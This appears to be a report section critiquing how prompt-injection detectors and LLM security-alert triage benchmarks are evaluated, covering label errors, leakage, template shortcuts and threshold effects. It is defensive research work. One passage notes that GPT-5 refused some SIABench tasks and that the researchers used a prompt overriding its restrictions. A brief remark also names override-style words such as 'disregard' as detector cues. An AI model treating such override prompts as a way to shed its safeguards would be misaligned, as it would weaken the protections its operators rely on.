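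### A record-by-record audit of a prompt-injection defence

Public test sets for prompt injection often combine older collections and keep their labels. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, examined such a set while auditing their own system, CASCADE. CASCADE screens text for applications that connect language models to outside tools, and it allows each text, blocks it or refers it to a person. Of the test set's 5,000 records, 3,479 are labelled malicious. The labels came from the source collections or from templates, and nobody had checked them independently.

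CASCADE flagged 178 of the 1,521 records labelled benign. The researchers read eight, drawn at random from the 143 that a simpler set of rules had not flagged. Four were ordinary requests that CASCADE had wrongly flagged, including one about repairing a cracked pipe and one for a book on machine learning. A fifth explicitly asked for software to carry out an attack, so its "benign" label was wrong. Another asked for sexually explicit fiction, which neither label was meant to cover.

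One clearly wrong label in eight is compatible with a rate anywhere from 0.3 to 53 percent among these flagged records. The rate also cannot be applied to the whole benign class, because a good detector flags mislabelled attacks far more often than harmless records. Reading the false positives is therefore an efficient way to find wrong labels but a poor way to estimate how many there are. It also finds wrong labels only among records the detector flags, since a mislabelled attack that the detector passes looks like a correct answer.

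A larger problem was that the formatting of the test set revealed many of the labels. About two-thirds of the records were texts placed inside one of five fixed templates that imitate a tool call. Four templates appeared only with malicious texts and one only with benign texts. A rule that checked only the template caught 72.8 percent of all malicious records with no false alarms. CASCADE's standalone rule engine, which has 93 patterns, caught 61.1 percent.

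Many texts appear both alone and in a template, so the researchers could measure the template's effect directly. CASCADE flagged 21.2 percent of benign texts when they appeared alone and 3.2 percent of the same texts inside the benign template. For malicious texts, the template raised detection from 86 to 98 percent. The labels may be correct, but a high score on these texts is weak evidence that the detector classified them by their content.

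The results also depended on how referrals to a person were counted. Without its optional language-model review, CASCADE has a recall of 94.8 percent and a false positive rate of 11.7 percent if referrals count as flags, but a recall of 0.8 percent and a false positive rate of 1.5 percent if only blocks count. The system referred 68.5 percent of all records, which is not apparent from either pair of figures.

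### *Chasing Shadows* and nine common pitfalls

Warnings about poor testing predate language models. In 2010, Sommer and Paxson explained why machine learning struggles to find new attacks in network traffic. In 2022, Arp, Quiring and colleagues listed ten recurring pitfalls in machine learning for security, including inaccurate labels, and found them widespread in papers from leading conferences.

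Arp and Quiring also worked on a follow-up about language models, *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025). It reviews all 72 papers that met its criteria at eight leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Evertz and colleagues presented the results at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in February 2026.

Fifteen researchers reviewed the papers. Two of them read each paper and judged, without seeing each other's verdicts, whether it had each of nine pitfalls. The pair then discussed their differences, and a larger group settled the 25 of 648 judgements on which a pair could not agree. Agreement averaged 0.55, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That is moderate, so the counts below are informed judgements rather than exact measurements. The counts include papers that the reviewers considered partly or probably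 affected.

| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Papers affected, of 72 | Papers that discuss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Nobody checks training data from the internet for planted material | 20 | 0 |
| Inaccurate labels from language models | A model assigns labels and nobody validates them | 15 | 9 |
| Data leakage | Training includes test data or information unavailable in practice | 47 | 10 |
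| Model collapse | A model trains on other models' output and quality may decline | At least 10 | 0 |
| Spurious correlations | The model relies on clues unrelated to the task | 22 | 2 |
| Context truncation | The input is too long and part of it is lost | 24 | 10 |
| Prompt sensitivity | One fixed or inadequate prompt determines the result | 23 | 5 |
| Surrogate fallacy | Claims about one model extend to others without tests | 34 | 5 |
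| Model ambiguity | The exact version of the model is unclear | 62 | 0 |

Every paper in the review had at least one pitfall, and authors discussed only 15.7 percent of the cases. A pitfall does not necessarily make a result wrong, and the most common one, an unclear model version, mainly prevents others from repeating the work. Of the 47 papers with leakage, 27 were only "likely" cases, for example because the test data had been public before the model's training ended. The review also covers more than security classification. Fifteen papers are about detecting software vulnerabilities, and none of the six topic groups is alert triage.

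Labels written by language models are a less common problem in the review, but they can undermine a whole evaluation if the model under test makes the same mistakes as the labelling model. Evertz and colleagues recommend that people check a large enough sample of these labels and that researchers report how often the checkers agree.

The team also tested how much some of the pitfalls matter. For model ambiguity, they repeated a published hate-speech experiment that had used a model described only as GPT-4. Recall was 82, 41 and 62 percent across three versions of the model. At least part of the difference came from differing definitions of hate speech. One version classed an abusive post about vaccination as hate speech, while a later one classed it as toxic but not hateful. Whether the later version was wrong depends on which definition the labels follow. A security team that changes model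 versions may therefore need to repeat its tests, even if the product name stays the same.

Another experiment trained a small code-writing model on its own output ten times in a row. The output became steadily more erratic and less like the original code. Training a classifier on synthetic attacks may carry a similar risk, but the experiment did not test a classifier, and it used only synthetic data after the first round.

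### Leaked answers and missing evidence

To measure the effect of leakage, Evertz and colleagues fine-tuned the code model CodeT5+ to recognise vulnerable functions in three public datasets. They kept 20 percent of each dataset for testing, then trained more models with increasing shares of that test set mixed into the training data. Leaking a fifth of the test set raised the F1 score by 0.08 to 0.11, and the score kept rising almost linearly as they leaked more. The gain is large enough to reverse a comparison between two classifiers, though its size may differ for other models and tasks.

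The same researchers looked for leakage in seven existing models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave each model the first half of each of 100 software change descriptions and 100 functions from one of the datasets and asked for the rest. No model reproduced any of them, even approximately. This is some evidence against memorisation, but a model could have learned from a text without being able to recite it. Evertz and colleagues consider it safest to test on data created after the model's training ended.

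Duplicate records can cause unnoticed leakage between training and test data. If a random split puts one copy of a record in the training data and another in the test set, the classifier has already been trained on the answer. Zaro removed 384,774 of about 2.1 million flows from the corrected CIC-IDS2017 data because they were exact copies or identical flows with conflicting labels. In CASCADE's test set, 27 percent of the records were extra copies. CASCADE also compares each text with a fixed list of examples, and 73 percent of that list appeared word for word in the test set. Among malicious texts without a template, CASCADE caught 92.4 percent of those on its list and 83.2 percent of the others.

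Truncation can make a label wrong for the text the model reads. If a function is too long, the software cuts off the end, but the function keeps its "vulnerable" label even when the vulnerable line is gone. Evertz and colleagues found that about 49 percent of the vulnerable functions in the three datasets were longer than 512 tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes), and 29 percent were longer than 1,024. Eight of the 15 papers on vulnerability detection used at least one model with a limit of 512 tokens or less. Current general models accept much longer inputs, so the problem mainly affects small fine-tuned classifiers. Truncation could also remove the decisive line from a long log extract.

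### How Cisco and AWS check labels

Cisco labels its data continuously, combining the verdicts of multiple language models, human reviewers and detection rules with the labels that came with the data. Swanda and colleagues argue that a detector trained on the output of a single labelling tool would be no better than that tool. Reviewers concentrate on detections in customer traffic and on cases with low or borderline confidence. When a false alarm occurs, they try to work out whether the detector failed or the labelling instructions were wrong, and they adjust the instructions if necessary.

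This focuses human review on cases where mistakes are likely, but an attack that all the sources confidently pass is unlikely to reach a reviewer. Reviewing a random sample of passed cases would help find such attacks, though the sample would need to be very large if attacks are rare. Swanda and colleagues do not report how often their final labels are wrong, so it is unclear whether the pipeline meets their own requirement.

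*The state of AI for security*, from Amazon Web Services, introduces the Deception Benchmark, a public test of whether models can distinguish vulnerable code from code that only looks risky. Several reviewers examine each label without seeing one another's answers or the reasoning behind the label. If they disagree, an adjudicator compares the arguments, and unresolved cases go to a person. The process repeats until reviewers dispute fewer than 3 percent of the scored samples.

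AWS moves any sample with a disputed label to a pool that does not count towards the score, and never changes the label itself. A mistaken objection can therefore remove a good sample from the score but cannot add a wrong label. The score counts 9,695 of the 14,822 samples. The uncounted samples remain mixed in with the rest, and AWS keeps all the labels secret, which makes it harder to train a model on the answers.

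A human check of 100 scored samples found no wrong labels, but by the rule of three, up to about 3 percent could still be wrong. That is precise enough to support the benchmark's main result, that with a simple prompt the twelve models flagged between 41 and 99 percent of the safe code, far above the 10 percent that AWS considers the maximum for a production tool. Supporting a claimed false positive rate of 0.1 percent would require about 3,000 checks without a mistake, to show that the label error is also that low.

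### What happens to the score when hard cases go

Removing disputed samples keeps wrong labels out, but it also tends to make the test easier, because cases that divide reviewers are often difficult for classifiers too. Suppose a test set has 900 clearly harmless cases, of which a classifier flags 9, and 100 disputed cases, of which it flags 30. If all the disputed cases are harmless, the false positive rate is 39 / 1,000, or 3.9 percent. Without them, it is 9 / 900, or 1 percent.

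The tester could instead report a range. If the 30 flagged cases are attacks and the other 70 are harmless, the rate is 9 / 970, or 0.9 percent. If the 30 are harmless and the 70 are attacks, the rate is 39 / 930, or 4.2 percent. The width of the range shows how much the result depends on the disputed labels.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş removed from CASCADE's test set the 609 records that also appeared in the system's list of examples. The false positive rate fell from 11.7 to 9.9 percent and recall rose slightly, although removing leaked answers should make a test harder. The test became easier overall because nine in ten of the removed records were texts without a template, the type on which CASCADE performed worst. On the 1,255 distinct texts without a template, the false positive rate was 21.1 percent and recall was 85.8 percent.

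Zaro's cleaning of the network data removes another kind of hard case, identical flows that carry different labels. No classifier can get all of these right, so dropping them raises the best possible score. A detector on a working network would still have to classify such flows.

AWS also selected in the opposite direction, by testing samples on leading models while building the benchmark and discarding or hardening those the models easily judged correctly. The high false positive rates therefore come from code designed to mislead, and a model would probably do better on ordinary code.

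## Benchmark tests on security alerts and logs

A benchmark is a fixed set of cases with known answers that researchers use to compare models. Several benchmarks for alert triage and log analysis came out in 2026, and their main results conflict. In some, language models catch nearly every attack but also flag much of the harmless activity. In others, they dismiss 40 percent or more of the attacks. Much of the conflict comes from differences in how the tests supply evidence and count errors.

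### AuditBench

Audit logs are an operating system's record of which program opened which file or contacted which machine. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) introduced AuditBench, a set of 51 audit log excerpts, each covering between 4 seconds and 36 minutes. They recorded 25 of them in their lab while carrying out either known attack techniques or ordinary work such as programming and email. The other 26 come from OpTC, a large public DARPA dataset.

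The labels for the lab scenarios come from the researchers' notes on what they did and when. OpTC has a written timeline of its attacks, but the times were often wrong by seconds, so three researchers searched the logs for the matching lines. Ten of the OpTC scenarios are harmless. Five are random minutes from machines that the attacks did not touch, and five surround false alarms raised by an existing detector.

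In the classification task, a model decides whether the activity is an attack. Three other tasks ask for specific actions: setting up lasting access to a machine (persistence), moving from one machine to another (lateral movement) and stealing data (exfiltration). Anand and colleagues tested five models, all released in 2025. On the OpTC classification scenarios, they had these results:

| Model | Attack scenarios caught | Harmless chunks flagged | False positive rate |
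|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5 of 5 | 12 of 145 | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5 of 5 | 12 of 145 | 8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 of 5 | 24 of 145 | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 of 5 | 115 of 145 | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 5 | 116 of 145 | 80% |

Each chunk is a block of up to 400 log lines, because a whole scenario can be too long for some models to read at once. An attack scenario counts as caught if the model flags any of its chunks, while each flagged chunk of a harmless scenario counts as a separate false positive. A model that flags many chunks can therefore easily reach perfect recall. The five attack scenarios contain 3, 5, 5, 7 and 6 chunks, so a program that flagged 80 percent of chunks at random would catch all five about 99 percent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's perfect recall is thus no evidence of skill. A program that flagged 8 percent at random would catch all five only about 0.5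 percent of the time, so GPT-5 does distinguish these attacks from harmless activity, though five attacks are too few for a precise estimate of recall.

The false positive rate per chunk also differs from the rate per alert. If each harmless scenario were one alert, a single flagged chunk would send it to an analyst. GPT-5's 12 flagged chunks could all come from one of the ten scenarios or be spread across all of them, so its false positive rate per alert could be anywhere from 10 to 100 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 116 flagged chunks must come from at least six of the ten.

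The ranking differed on the lab scenarios. Llama 4 Maverick made no classification errors there, while GPT-5 mini missed three of the five attacks. Both Gemini models flagged 18 of the 21 harmless chunks.

Missed attacks were often the larger problem when the task was to find specific actions. The OpTC dataset contains 19 lateral movements. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, found 7 of them, and GPT-5 found 1. The false positive rates look tiny because the researchers divided the number of false positives by the number of log lines. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 0.05 percent, but 33 of the 39 lateral movements it reported were false.

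Anand and colleagues also examined the 19 false alarms that at least four of the models shared, all in OpTC. In 18, the models' explanations relied heavily on the names of files, programs or tasks, such as a scheduled task called "clear_logs". Four of the 19 involved activity that a security team might reasonably want to investigate, such as disabling system integrity checks. The researchers kept DARPA's classification of these four as harmless but acknowledged that other teams might disagree.

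Most false alarms were not shared across models, and 350 came from only one or two models. The researchers suggest combining several models to reduce such errors. Requiring models to agree would remove many false alarms but also discard attacks that only one model finds, which could be harmful in a task like detecting lateral movement.

### Prompt, log format and model size

Anand and colleagues wrote two prompts for each task. The second has more detailed instructions, asks for evidence for and against an attack, and requires a verdict of low, medium or high suspicion. This prompt raised GPT-5 mini's F1 score from 0.12 to 0.62 on exfiltration and from 0.12 to 0.58 on persistence, mainly by reducing false alarms. On classification with the compact log format, it raised Llama 4 Maverick's score from 0.17 to 0.45 but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 0.22 to 0.13. The researchers had revised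 the prompts after studying false alarms in some of the lab scenarios, which also count towards the scores, so part of the improvement may be specific to this benchmark.

The three levels of suspicion act as a coarse threshold. The main results count only "high" as a flag. Counting "medium" as well changes the classification results across the lab and OpTC scenarios as follows:

| Model | False positive rate, "high" only | False positive rate, "medium" or "high" | Change in recall |
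|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7% | 30% | From 70% to 100% |
| GPT-5 | 9% | 37% | None |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14% | 81% | None |

How well a threshold works depends on the model. GPT-5 mini caught three more attacks at the lower threshold, but the other two models raised more false alarms without catching any more attacks.

Log format also affected the results. The researchers converted raw logs into a compact form in which each line describes one action, such as a program opening a file. In one scenario, this reduced 1.2 million lines to 5,198. Llama 4 Maverick did better with the compact form on every task, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did as well or better with raw logs. GPT-5 mini classified every scenario correctly from the raw logs but caught none of the attacks in the compact form. That comparison includes only three attacks, so a few cases can produce large differences in score. Of the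 75 false alarms the models raised on scenarios available in both formats, only one occurred in both.

The reported error rate also depends on chunk length. On the lab scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 67 percent of harmless chunks when each had up to 200 lines and 100 percent when each had up to 1,600. The number of false alarms fell from 26 to 7, but only because there were fewer chunks to flag. False positive rates from different studies are hard to compare unless they are calculated over the same unit.

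Larger models had no consistent advantage. With compact logs, the best of the three smaller models matched or beat the best of the two larger ones in six of eight comparisons. This method favours the smaller group, because it has more models and a different one can be the best on each task. The smaller group also includes Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters. The result is a reason to test cheaper models, but it provides little evidence about the much smaller ones that an organisation could run on a single machine.

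### Missed attacks after empty searches

In ALERT-BENCH, which Tsegai and colleagues released in October 2026, an agent has to find its own evidence about each of 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from attacks. The researchers ran GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, with five common ways of organising an investigation. The counts below follow from the totals and rates in their paper:

| Approach | Procedure | Attacks missed | False alarms |
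|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Make a few searches, then give a verdict | 91 (40.4%) | 1 |
| ReAct | Use each result to choose the next search | 116 (51.6%) | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | Run three investigations and take a majority vote | 122 (54.2%) | 3 |
| Self-Refine | Investigate, then criticise and revise the verdict | 115 (51.1%) | 65 |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigate, then ask and answer checking questions | 158 (70.2%) | 69 |

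Across the five approaches, 211 of the 602 wrong dismissals of attack alerts came after investigations that retrieved no records. ReAct dismissed 98.6 percent of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3 percent when at least one did. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0 and 27.6 percent.

The agents usually closed an alert when their searches returned no records. This was correct for 937 alerts, as most alerts are harmless, but 18 percent of the dismissals made without any records were missed attacks. The empty searches may not have caused these mistakes, since an attack that leaves few traces is harder both to search for and to recognise. However, a comparison of Direct-Prompt and ReAct suggests that retrieval mattered. When their searches returned records, the two escalated similar shares of attacks (72 and 70 percent), but ReAct ended up with no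 records much more often.

Asking the model to review its own work made the results worse. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 correct ones wrong, mostly by turning correct dismissals into false alarms. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and made 132 wrong, and the number of attacks detected fell from 121 to 67. The same model could therefore become more or less suspicious depending on the review method.

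The approaches also missed different attacks. Together they caught 199 of the 225, or 88 percent, while the best single approach caught 60 percent. GPT-4.1 could therefore recognise most of these attacks with at least one approach, but no single approach caught them reliably.

### AIDA and the two-rule shortcut

Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, which divides the work among separate model calls. One investigates and proposes a verdict, another challenges it without seeing the private reasoning behind it, and a third decides. Closing an alert requires stronger evidence than escalating it. With the same model and search tools, AIDA missed 7 attacks, or 3.1 percent, and raised 12 false alarms. It sent 18.4 percent of all alerts to an analyst. Each alert cost about 11 US cents and took about 13 seconds.

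The paper's breakdown of alerts by detection rule makes this result less impressive:

| What triggered the alert | Attack alerts | Harmless alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Web server error | 187 | 0 |
| Repeated web server errors from one source | 33 | 0 |
| Start of an encrypted connection | 3 | 273 |
| Successful mail login | 0 | 433 |
| General event from a network detector | 0 | 275 |
| Antivirus database update | 0 | 25 |
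| 14 other rules | 2 | 16 |
| Total | 225 | 1,022 |

The first two rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A program that escalated every alert from these two rules and closed everything else, without reading any logs, would miss five attacks and raise no false alarms. Its F1 score would be 0.989, compared with AIDA's 0.958.

Such a program would be useless on most real networks, where broken links and misconfigured software also cause web server errors. It also depends on knowing the answers in advance. Its high score shows that the benchmark cannot distinguish an agent that investigates well from one that treats every web server error as an attack. AIDA caught 217 of the 220 alerts from the two kinds of web scanning but only one of the five from other attack activity.

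The poor results of the five earlier approaches should also be interpreted narrowly, because the attacks they failed to escalate were mostly scanning, in which an attacker probes a website for weak points. Some security teams close alerts about such probes unless the attacker gets in. The number of misses, like the base rate at the US supercomputing centre, depends heavily on whether failed attempts count as attacks.

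AIDA's instructions tell the model that a scanning alert's own content may be the only sign of an attack, and that finding no related events does not show the alert is harmless. The researchers refined the instructions on 170 other alerts from the same recorded scenario, then tested parts of the system on 300 of the benchmark's alerts, including 54 attacks. The investigating role alone caught 50 attacks with 5 false alarms, while the full system caught 50 with 1. Most of the gain in recall therefore seems to come from the investigating role's instructions and handling of evidence. The extra roles may reduce false alarms, but the difference in F1 could be due to chance.

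A second scenario is better evidence that AIDA can handle other attacks. It has 337 alerts, 20 of them from attacks that included password cracking, remote commands and data theft. AIDA caught 19 of the 20 and raised two false alarms. With only 20 attack alerts, its true recall could be as low as about 78 percent. The paper doesn't break down this scenario's results by rule, so a simple lookup might again do well.

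### When "uncertain" counts as a miss

In May 2026, Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* (2026) reported that four models had failed to identify any malicious activity when given only an alert and a summary of the logs. The article covers the experiment by Eilertsen and colleagues. Their paper describes the models without search as wrongly calling the malicious runs benign, but its table of verdicts is less clear-cut. Each figure below is a number of runs out of 100:

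| Model | Attack logs, no search: "uncertain" | Attack logs, no search: "benign" | Attack logs, with search: "malicious" | Harmless logs, with search: "benign" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 99 | 1 | 94 | 89 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0 | 100 | 81 | 52 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 65 | 35 | 95 | 85 |

Without search, 264 of the 400 runs on the attack logs ended in "uncertain". If a security team sent all uncertain cases to an analyst, GPT-5-mini would have closed none of the attack runs and Claude 3 Haiku only one. But neither model was much help without search, because GPT-5-mini was also uncertain about all the harmless runs and Claude 3 Haiku about 86 percent of them.

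"Uncertain" was a reasonable answer without search, because the prompt did not include the failed logins that revealed the attack. The models with search could look up those logins, and their instructions listed repeated login failures and activity concentrated at one address as signs to look for, which closely matches the attack in the test. The experiment is good evidence that a model needs the relevant records, but it does not measure how often a model would find them in other attacks.

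The searching models called only 2 of the 400 harmless runs malicious, a rate of 0.5 percent, and called another 172 uncertain. If the uncertain runs also went to an analyst, 43.5 percent of the harmless runs would need attention.

### Network recordings and cloud incidents

SIABench, by Jajodia and colleagues at Concordia University and Canada's defence research agency, has separate tests for triage and deeper investigation. For triage, the researchers ran two standard detectors over public network recordings and matched the resulting alerts to the datasets' labels. One source is CIC-IDS2017, with the labelling problems described above, but it supplied only five of the attack alerts. A model receives an alert and a recording of about 10,000 packets, and decides whether the alert is real. Adding up the results from both datasets gives:

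| Model | Real attacks recognised, of 55 | False alarms dismissed, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54 | 73 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 51 | 68 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47 | 46 |

GPT-5 made no false positive errors in 80 cases, but its true false positive rate could still be nearly 4 percent. GPT-4o mini, a cheaper model from 2024, accepted more than 40 percent of the false alarms as real.

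Most of the cases come from a dataset that stores harmless and malicious traffic in separate recordings. A model can often answer correctly by deciding whether the recording contains an attack, without checking the particular alert. An analyst's task is harder when a false alarm occurs on a machine that is also under attack. The test also leaves out refusals, because GPT-5 initially rejected some SIABench tasks as policy violations and the researchers used a prompt that overrode its restrictions. A security team using the model without such a prompt might get no verdict in these cases.

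The investigation part covers 25 incidents with 229 questions, such as which machine an attacker used or whether data left the network. Jajodia and colleagues tested 11 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered an average of 82 percent of the questions per incident, but it got every question right in only 8 of the 25 incidents. GPT-5 averaged 81 percent and got every question right in 5. An early mistake could lead to several later wrong answers, such as when a model failed to extract a malicious file that it then needed to examine. Since all 25 incidents are real attacks, these scores do not measure false alarms.

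The incidents came from public training sites, so the models might have learned some of the answers during training. To check, the researchers also gave GPT-5 four challenges published after its training data ended. It answered 17 of 20 questions correctly, which suggests that memory was not the main reason for its high score.

*SIR-Bench*, by researchers at Amazon Web Services, covers attacks on cloud accounts. The team replayed 129 patterns from the company's incident records in test accounts. A language model then helped create variations, and security engineers rejected about 15 percent of these as unrealistic or lacking evidence. The final set contains 475 attacks and 319 false alarms. One engineer labelled each case and another reviewed it, and they agreed on the verdict 94.2 percent of the time.

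The team's own agent caught 97.1 percent of the attacks, missing 14, and dismissed 73.4 percent of the false alarms, wrongly escalating 85. Performance varied by type of incident:

| Type of incident | Attacks caught | False alarms dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Password guessing | 99.3% | 61.0% |
| Unauthorised access | 97.3% | 76.8% |
| Misconfiguration | 94.0% | 82.7% |
| Malicious file execution | 96.3% | 47.8% |

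The four rates for false alarms imply about 100 wrong escalations instead of the reported 85, which would lower the overall dismissal rate to about 69 percent. The results for attacks are consistent with the reported total of 14 misses.

The agent had the most trouble dismissing false alarms about malicious files. It could read only the log of actions taken through the cloud provider's controls. That log does not record which programs run inside a machine, so a better model would lack the same evidence. The agent also found only 18 to 42 percent of the additional evidence the engineers expected, depending on the type of incident, so it often gave the right verdict after an incomplete investigation.

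The paper compares the agent with analysts who catch 85 to 90 percent of attacks and dismiss 70 to 80 percent of false alarms, according to operational data. This comparison is weak because the analysts did not work on the same cases and operational records tend to omit attacks that nobody noticed. The 794 cases are also less varied than their number suggests, because there are about six for each original pattern.

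Attacks make up 60 percent of the benchmark. If they made up 19 percent, as they do in the incidents that Microsoft's customers graded, the published error rates would give a precision of about 46 percent, meaning that more than half of the escalated incidents would be false alarms.

### The same code before and after a fix

A paired test gives a model two nearly identical cases that need different answers. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) uses this design for software flaws. It covers 500 known vulnerabilities from 290 code collections, with each collection saved immediately before and after the fix. A model receives a general description of the type of flaw and must name the affected files in the earlier version and no files in the later one.

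The best of 27 models had an F1 score of 0.229 for identifying the vulnerable files, and in 38.4 percent of the tasks no model found a correct file. The test pairs code from before and after a fix, so a model can't do well on both by flagging everything or nothing. Some models that were good at finding vulnerable files also reported files in the fixed code.

The design has its own weaknesses. In the fixed version, a model that runs out of time without answering counts as correct. A fixed collection may also contain another flaw of the same type, and a model that finds it is scored as giving a false positive. Pairs like these would still be useful for alerts. If ALERT-BENCH had included a harmless web server error for each malicious one, the two-rule shortcut would have raised 220 false alarms.

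### Why the results point in opposite directions

Language models show no general tendency to be too suspicious or too trusting in these tests. In AuditBench alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 80 percent of the harmless OpTC chunks in the classification task but missed 13 of the 19 lateral movements. Deciding that something in a log looks wrong is much easier than identifying the exact action and the machine involved.

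Results differ between the benchmarks partly because the models have different access to evidence. AuditBench gives the model every log line from the period around an attack, including many harmless events that look unusual, which makes false alarms more likely. In ALERT-BENCH, a poorly chosen search can miss the relevant events, and the agents tended to treat the absence of records as reassuring, which makes missed attacks more likely.

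The benchmarks also differ in their harmless cases. Half of AuditBench's harmless OpTC scenarios were included because another detector had mistaken them for attacks. ALERT-BENCH's harmless cases are mostly routine logins, network events and encrypted connections, which are easier to dismiss. A model that behaves the same way on both benchmarks could therefore appear over-suspicious on AuditBench and precise on ALERT-BENCH.

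The choice of model still matters when everything else stays the same. Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA with five open-weight models, which organisations can download and run themselves, on the same 300 alerts:

| Model | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 58% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 61% | 87% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 93% | 98% |

Gemma 4 caught every attack but raised many false alarms. GPT-OSS was more precise but missed two in five attacks. The small Qwen model did as well as GPT-4.1, which is encouraging for organisations that want to keep their data in-house, although the 300 alerts come from the scenario in which two rules are enough to identify nearly all the attacks.

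Most of the commercial models in these studies are now old, so the scores are poor estimates of what the best current models can do. Claude 3 Haiku dates from March 2024, GPT-4.1 from April 2025, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from August and September 2025. The newest named models in the alert and log tests are Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, both from 2026. The model behind the *SIR-Bench* agent is not public.

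Newer models have generally scored higher on the same tasks. In SIABench's investigations, GPT-4o, released in May 2024, answered 58 percent of questions correctly on average, while GPT-5 answered 81 percent. Progress on false alarms is less predictable. A newer model inside the AlignmentCheck monitor sharply reduced them on only one of two benchmarks.

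## Stress tests of small fine-tuned detectors

The small models in the alert benchmarks were general-purpose models given a prompt. Many security products instead use a model fine-tuned for a single task, such as detecting prompt injection, and the published scores for these detectors are often close to perfect. Those scores usually come from tests on held-out examples from the same datasets as the training examples. On data from other sources, the detectors can miss many more attacks, raise many more false alarms, or both.

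### How a detector learns the wrong feature

During fine-tuning, a model can learn to rely on any feature that helps predict the labels. If all the attacks in a training set came from a hacking competition and all the harmless texts were office emails, a model could separate them almost perfectly by checking for greetings and signatures, without learning anything about attacks. It would also score well on a random tenth of the data set aside for testing, because the harmless texts there would have greetings and signatures too. The shortcut would fail only when the model received a harmless text that wasn't an email, or an email that contained an attack.

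The detector in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* was 100 percent accurate on a random tenth of its training pool. The researchers had built the prompts from shared templates, and 70.1 percent of the test rows began with the same 50 characters as a training row. When they withheld three types of attack from training, kept the same training settings and tested mostly on the withheld types, accuracy fell to 75.5 percent.

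### Holding out a whole dataset

*When Benchmarks Lie*, by Max Fomin of the security company Zenity, uses a stricter procedure called leave-one-dataset-out testing. Fomin collected 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text and merged two closely related ones, leaving 17. He trained a classifier on 16 of them, tested it on the other, and repeated this until each dataset had been left out once. The classifiers were probes, which take a language model's internal activity as input, but like fine-tuned models, they are trained on labelled examples.

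The area under the ROC curve was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, where the training data includes other examples from each test dataset, and 0.912 when whole datasets were left out of training. The chance that a random attack scores lower than a random harmless text therefore rose from 0.4 to 8.8 percent. Across four language models, the area fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points. Some of the drop may come from pooling the scores of 17 separately trained classifiers, which may not be on the same scale. But accuracy also fell on individual datasets, by 1.2 to 25.4 points on the six that have official test sets.

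Fomin also trained a classifier to name the dataset that a text came from, and it was right 96.6 percent of the time. Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text, so recognising one of them is enough to get the label right. But the average drop was still 12.5 points on five datasets with a real mix of both. Standard remedies, such as giving some examples more weight or balancing the two classes, did not close the gap.

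A buyer usually can't retrain a vendor's detector 17 times. The closest substitute is to test it on data the vendor did not use, which requires the vendor to disclose its training sources.

### PIDS-Bench

*PIDS-Bench*, which Yusuf Khalid Shire and Sang-Chul Kim of Kookmin University released in September 2026, tests prompt-injection detectors on ordinary examples and on several deliberately difficult sets. Shire and Kim trained three detectors on 27,093 prompts: two small language models, DeBERTa-v3 and DistilBERT, and a simple statistical classifier based on word frequencies. They trained each one five times with different random starting points. They kept all paraphrases of a prompt on the same side of the split between training and test data, which prevents the most obvious form of leakage.

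One of the difficult sets contains 1,472 harmless prompts about security and related subjects. Of these, 872 come from three public collections of conversations and instructions, chosen with a topic filter. The researchers wrote the other 600 to resemble attacks. One of them checked 200 of the prompts and found three that were not clearly harmless. A second reviewer, who could not see those verdicts, agreed on 199 of the 200. Wrong labels therefore explain very little of the following results, which use a threshold of 0.5:

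| Detector | F1 on the ordinary test | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | Outside security-related prompts flagged | Specially written prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.988 | 1.2% | 31.4% | 48.1% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 2.5% | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| Word frequencies | 0.966 | 5.1% | 46.2% | 33.2% |

The word-frequency classifier is simple enough to inspect. It treats words such as "disregard", "system" and "tool" as strong signs of an attack, but people also use them in harmless questions about AI security. For example, a request for help writing instructions that resist hijacking scored 0.85. The two language models may rely on similar cues, but Shire and Kim did not test this.

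They also looked for a threshold that would keep F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging no more than 10 percent of the outside prompts, but found none for any of the three detectors in any training run. For DeBERTa-v3, the lowest flagging rate that met the F1 requirement averaged 22.6 percent. In one run, 32.1 percent of the security-related prompts scored 0.9 or more and 62.8 percent scored 0.1 or less. About 5 percent scored in between, so moving the threshold within that range changes few verdicts.

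This also explains why the threshold with the best F1 on a separate validation set ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 across the five runs of DeBERTa-v3, although only the random starting point differed. Performance hardly changed because so few scores fell in the middle, so the instability is less harmful than it looks. However, a threshold of 0.9 is not evidence that a detector raises alarms sparingly.

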